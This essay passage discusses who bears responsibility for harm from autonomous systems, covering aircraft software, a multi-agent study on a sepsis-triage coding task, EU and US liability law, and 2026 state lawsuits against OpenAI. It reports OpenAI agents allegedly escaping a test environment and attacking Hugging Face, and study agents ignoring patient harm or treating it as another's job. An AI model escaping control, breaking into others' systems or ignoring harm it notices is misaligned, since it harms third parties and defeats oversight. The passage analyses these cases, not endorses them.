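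Blame for the crashes was hard to assign, even though the software was simple. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and left it out of the pilots' manuals. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees. In the Indonesian case, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and the airline kept the aircraft in service after the same problem occurred on its previous flight. Some American commentators blamed the pilots. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the regulator. In 2022 a jury acquitted a former Boeing test pilot, the only individual prosecutors had charged.

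Matthias could reply that this was not a responsibility gap in his sense, because a maker cannot pass control of a program to the operator if the manual leaves it out. The maker therefore remains responsible. That seems right, and it makes the MAX a case of many hands. But no individual was convicted, so for the relatives of the dead the practical result was much like the one Matthias feared from learning machines.

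Blame can therefore be hard to place even when a machine does not learn. Nor was learning clearly the main problem in Tempe. Training may explain why the software misclassified Herzberg, but people had decided not to account for jaywalkers, to deactivate the Volvo's emergency braking and to leave one operator alone with a dull task.

Learning may make a bigger difference after an accident. Boeing's engineers could read the rules that MCAS followed and rewrite them so that it compared both sensors and did not keep pushing the nose down. Engineers cannot confirm that a neural network will recognise every closed lane by checking its weights, so they must rely on tests. Waymo's trouble with construction zones after its June recall is consistent with this difficulty, although learning may not have been the cause. A maker that cannot be sure a repair has worked needs stronger evidence before it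 puts the machine back to work, and is easier to blame if it does not wait for that evidence.

### Teams of software agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several language-model agents, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for the result. This is the problem of many hands, with AI agents in place of people. Groups of agents can cause harm, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone still do so when they work together towards a shared goal.

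In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They learned from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 more, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000, which is impossible. Catching 27 of the 28 costs at least

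(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The budget pays for only 14 treatments, so a program that respected it could catch half the cases at most.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders could not message one another, and all the agents in a team used the same model. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

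More capable models do not always make worse teams. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how well its model does alone, or from how a team did on another task.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility. The term comes from social psychology, where John Darley and Bibb Latané found in 1968 that people were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others were present. To look for something similar among the agents, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than the single agent.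 Some agents noticed the harm and ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job.

For each arrangement, the table shows the percentage of sepsis cases caught minus the percentage the ordinary team caught, averaged across the models. The second column compares runs that were alike in whether an agent tested, discovered and tried to fix the problem.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain after allowing for the three behaviours |
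|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious about their own parts. Only the safety lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. Having agents review one another's work did not, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

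This is good evidence about the sepsis task, but the explanation may not hold everywhere. The researchers did not control which teams tested their programs, so something else may have caused both the testing and the better results. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run ended, although it had to support its findings with quotations. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models.

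Whether the teams did wrong is also debatable. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's choice as the standard, but a team that caught fewer cases was also closer to the budget it had been given. Coders who keep to their own part of a program are following instructions, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it disagreed could be dangerous too. The fault lies mainly in how the work was divided, since nobody had the job of checking the whole.

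"Diffusion of responsibility" here describes how the agents behaved. It does not imply that they had any moral responsibility to lose, or that they felt less guilty in a group, as human bystanders might. The effect also does not depend on learning during operation, because the same model with the same weights behaved differently when the work was organised differently.

This puts much of the responsibility on whoever sets up the team. Even if Tibebu and Shemtaga are right that some groups leave responsibility that nobody can bear, a hospital manager can still reduce the danger by appointing a safety lead, and she is easier to blame if she knows this and does not appoint one. If she does appoint one, she must still answer for what happens. She cannot blame the software she chose for the job if patients die because it missed a fault.

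## How law has classified autonomous systems

When faulty software kills a patient, a court may order its maker to compensate the family even if nobody at the company was to blame. Courts have to decide who pays even if philosophers leave open who is responsible, and they usually do so by treating the machine as something the law already recognises. Lawmakers and judges have considered treating autonomous systems as persons, products, or instruments of the companies that use them. If one of these categories fits learning machines fairly well, that is some evidence that they are not a new class of entity.

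### Liability without fault

Even when the law requires fault, a court may find it where a philosopher would not. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a hayrick that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers said that he had honestly used his best judgement. The court instead held him to the standard of a prudent man, so someone can be negligent in law while doing his best.

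Strict liability requires no fault. The Californian judge Roger Traynor defended it in 1944, in the case of a waitress whose hand was cut by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He argued that the maker should pay even if it had been careful. A maker can foresee and guard against some dangers, he reasoned, and it can insure itself and spread the cost among its customers, while the injury may ruin the victim.

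Suppose 10,000 home robots injure four people a year, at an average cost of $50,000 per injury. The expected harm per robot is (4/10,000) × $50,000 = $20. A better sensor would cost $30 per robot and prevent two of the injuries, which would reduce the expected harm by $10 per robot. Under a well-known American test, leaving out a precaution is negligent only if the precaution costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The maker is therefore not negligent, and under a negligence rule the four victims bear the full $200,000. Under strict liability, the maker pays them and can add $20 to the price of each robot.

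Strict liability requires a defendant who has some connection with the harm and is well placed to prevent it or pay for it. Matthias feared that learning machines would undermine the foundation of legal liability because nobody controls what they do, but strict liability never depended on that kind of control.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution, asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm from robots. Its preamble raises a legal version of Matthias's worry, that the traditional rules may not identify anyone who has to pay when a robot makes its own decisions. Most of the proposed solutions were modest, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most radical was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" who would have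 to make good any damage they caused. The Parliament accepted that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in a 2018 open letter. They argued that a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, and that the company was no better a model because humans always represent and direct a company. They also thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction.

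The last objection was strong in 2018 but has weakened since. The argument about human rights depends on legal personhood being all or nothing, which Leibo and colleagues deny. The argument about companies is based only on how they have worked so far. A more practical difficulty is that a robot owns nothing. Someone would have to give it money before it could pay a victim, and a manufacturer might prefer to give it too little.

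The Commission never proposed electronic personality. In 2019 an expert group it had appointed concluded that such a status was unnecessary, because the law could attribute harm caused by AI systems to existing people and companies. In October 2020 the Parliament itself agreed that these systems did not need legal personality.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded much the same list from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. The lists suggest legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about machines. These laws are therefore weak evidence that anyone examined learning machines and found they lacked something a person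 must have.

People may also find ways around a ban. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American company law might already let people set up a limited liability company, put a program in charge of it, and then withdraw. The company would be the legal person, but the program would make its decisions. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this arrangement.

### Products that learn

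The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classifies software as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Each member state has to put the new rules into its own law.

In Matthias's case of a child hurt by a galloping robot dog, he thought the robot's ability to go on learning after sale removed the maker's responsibility. Under the directive, that ability is a reason to hold the maker liable. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a court judging this must consider the effect of any such ability. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the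 harm that results.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left the factory. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within its control, and being able to send updates counts as control. A maker that can still change how the dog behaves therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that the dog learned the dangerous behavior after it left the factory.

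The child's parents would also have trouble proving what went wrong inside a neural network. The court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the parents present a plausible case. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, but the parents show that a defect is likely, the court must presume a defect unless the maker proves otherwise. If several companies are liable, the parents can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies can divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

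One defence comes close to preserving the responsibility gap. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available up to the time it gave up control of the product. Member states may remove this defence, but where they keep it, a victim of an unforeseeable danger could still go uncompensated. The maker of the dog would probably find the defence hard to use, since engineers have known for decades that learning machines find solutions nobody expected.

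The directive is also limited to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover someone who only loses money or a job because of a program's mistake, and it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue over AI systems under national fault rules, which cover more kinds of harm. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such claims still depend on national law, which may require them to prove fault without being able to inspect the system.

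### Instruments of a company

In 2022, shortly after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after the journey, and the airline refused to pay him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled in his favour and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

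Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The decision is sensible but limited. It does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not have to consider whether the chatbot had learned anything. Air Canada would probably have lost even if a human employee had given the same advice, because companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. The case shows that a company cannot avoid liability by saying that a machine gave the advice, but it does not settle how independent a machine would have to be before it could no longer be compared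 to a web page.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026, and some AI developers had tried to use this defence. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell expressed concern about cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

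AB 316 bars a company from arguing that its robot decided for itself what to do, but it does not make companies strictly liable. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, people were already responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care, and in an ordinary negligence case the victim still has to prove that lack of care. A defendant may also still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. Matthias's argument therefore survives in its stronger form, which is that nobody could have known what the machine would do.

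### The suits against OpenAI

State governments are now testing these categories in lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Texas sued later that month, and California and Oregon followed in November. By early December, no court was known to have ruled on the merits of any of these suits.

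According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of making the chatbot flattering and humanlike so that users would depend on it. Iowa's suit has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Arkansas wants testing of advanced models to stop until there are adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

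California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after escaping from a test environment. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days. The complaint adds that, by the company's own account to state lawyers, agents slipped out of its control on more than 80 occasions in tests. California wants the court to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up any profits from misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

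The states rely on several legal theories, which classify the system differently.

| Theory | What allegedly went wrong | How it treats the AI system | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or unfair business practices | The company misled people about safety or ran its business unfairly | As part of a business | Florida, the eight states, Oregon, California |
| Product liability | The design or the warnings were defective | As a product | Florida |
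| Negligence | The company took too little care | As something in the company's charge | Florida, Oregon |
| Public nuisance | The company's conduct endangers the public | As a source of danger | Florida, the eight states, Oregon, California |

None of these theories treats the machine as a wrongdoer. The most common theory, deceptive practices, hardly depends on what the machine is, because a false claim about a chatbot's safety is wrong for the same reason as a false claim about a cough syrup. The eight states did not wait for federal rules on AI, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, and they did not need a theory of artificial agency.

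Product liability depends on what the machine is, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. The company asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families and survivors amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida had decided in a case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, that an app could be a product with respect to its design, but not the ideas expressed in it. The parties later agreed to settle, so the decision remains a preliminary one by a single trial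 judge.

That distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a car. If ChatGPT flatters a suicidal teenager, the flattery may be a design flaw, but it consists entirely of words. A court will be reluctant to find a defect if it treats those words as the contents of a book, and more willing if it treats them as the behaviour of a device.

OpenAI has answered the October suits by pointing to its protections for young users. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said no system is perfect and the company would keep improving its safeguards. He also complained that the California suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but it also suggests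 that the danger was well known, which makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

Foreseeability is likely to matter a great deal. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". If AB 316 applies to the state's claims, the company cannot use the lack of human direction as a defence. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", blames the company's culture and rejects stories about rogue AI. He may be right, but a prosecutor who wants a company to pay has reason to play down how independent its machines were.

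In the suits, personhood comes up as something OpenAI should stop imitating. Florida has asked for a temporary order that would, among other things, forbid ChatGPT to present itself as conscious or use first-person language, and ban offering it to minors (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026). In the state's view, the danger comes partly from people treating a product as a person, whatever the product really is.

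### Payment and blame

So far, lawmakers have extended existing legal categories to cover autonomous systems instead of adding a new one. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the American privacy group EPIC, sums up this approach in the phrase "No law has an AI exemption." But extending the categories has required some new rules. Some stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and others have courts consider what a product has learned since it was sold when they judge whether it is defective. Legislators evidently thought that learning and autonomy would cause trouble within the old categories, though not enough to abandon them.

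This is good evidence that society can usually compensate victims without deciding whether machines are moral agents. It is much weaker evidence that philosophers can do without a new category, because payment is easier to transfer than blame. A careful manufacturer can insure against liability, and the insurer's money is as useful to an injured child as the manufacturer's, but the insurer can't take on the manufacturer's guilt. If the maker of the robot dog took every reasonable precaution, the child's family may receive full compensation and still have no one to blame.

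Criminal law is a better test, since a conviction usually implies blame and most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Under US federal law, someone who intentionally breaks into another company's computers commits a crime. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, but prosecutors cannot charge the agents, and OpenAI says that no human directed the attack. If that is true, nobody may have had the intent that the offence requires. California's civil claims avoid this problem because they focus on what the company did before the attack. They may be enough to make OpenAI pay and change its practices, but they would not find anyone guilty of the break-in, as a human hacker could be. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would say that nothing is missing as long as the court correctly identifies the company's own faults, though Danaher would expect some people to still want a culprit.

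Legal personhood is also a poor guide to whether a machine could be wronged. Companies are legal persons, though few people think they can suffer, and the law denied personhood to slaves, who could. Refusing to make AI a legal person therefore does not show that it lacks moral standing, and the European Parliament would not have shown that it has moral standing by creating electronic persons.

Even compensation becomes difficult when there is no company to sue. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent built on open-source code from contributors around the world. The harm it causes might be impossible to trace to any of them. If they wrote the code outside any business, the EU directive would not apply to it, and if the agent has outlived its owner, nobody is using it as an instrument. A court could still seize the agent's money, and some form of legal personhood might make that easier. If the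 agent had no money, the victim might have to rely on a compensation fund, which can pay without a defendant.
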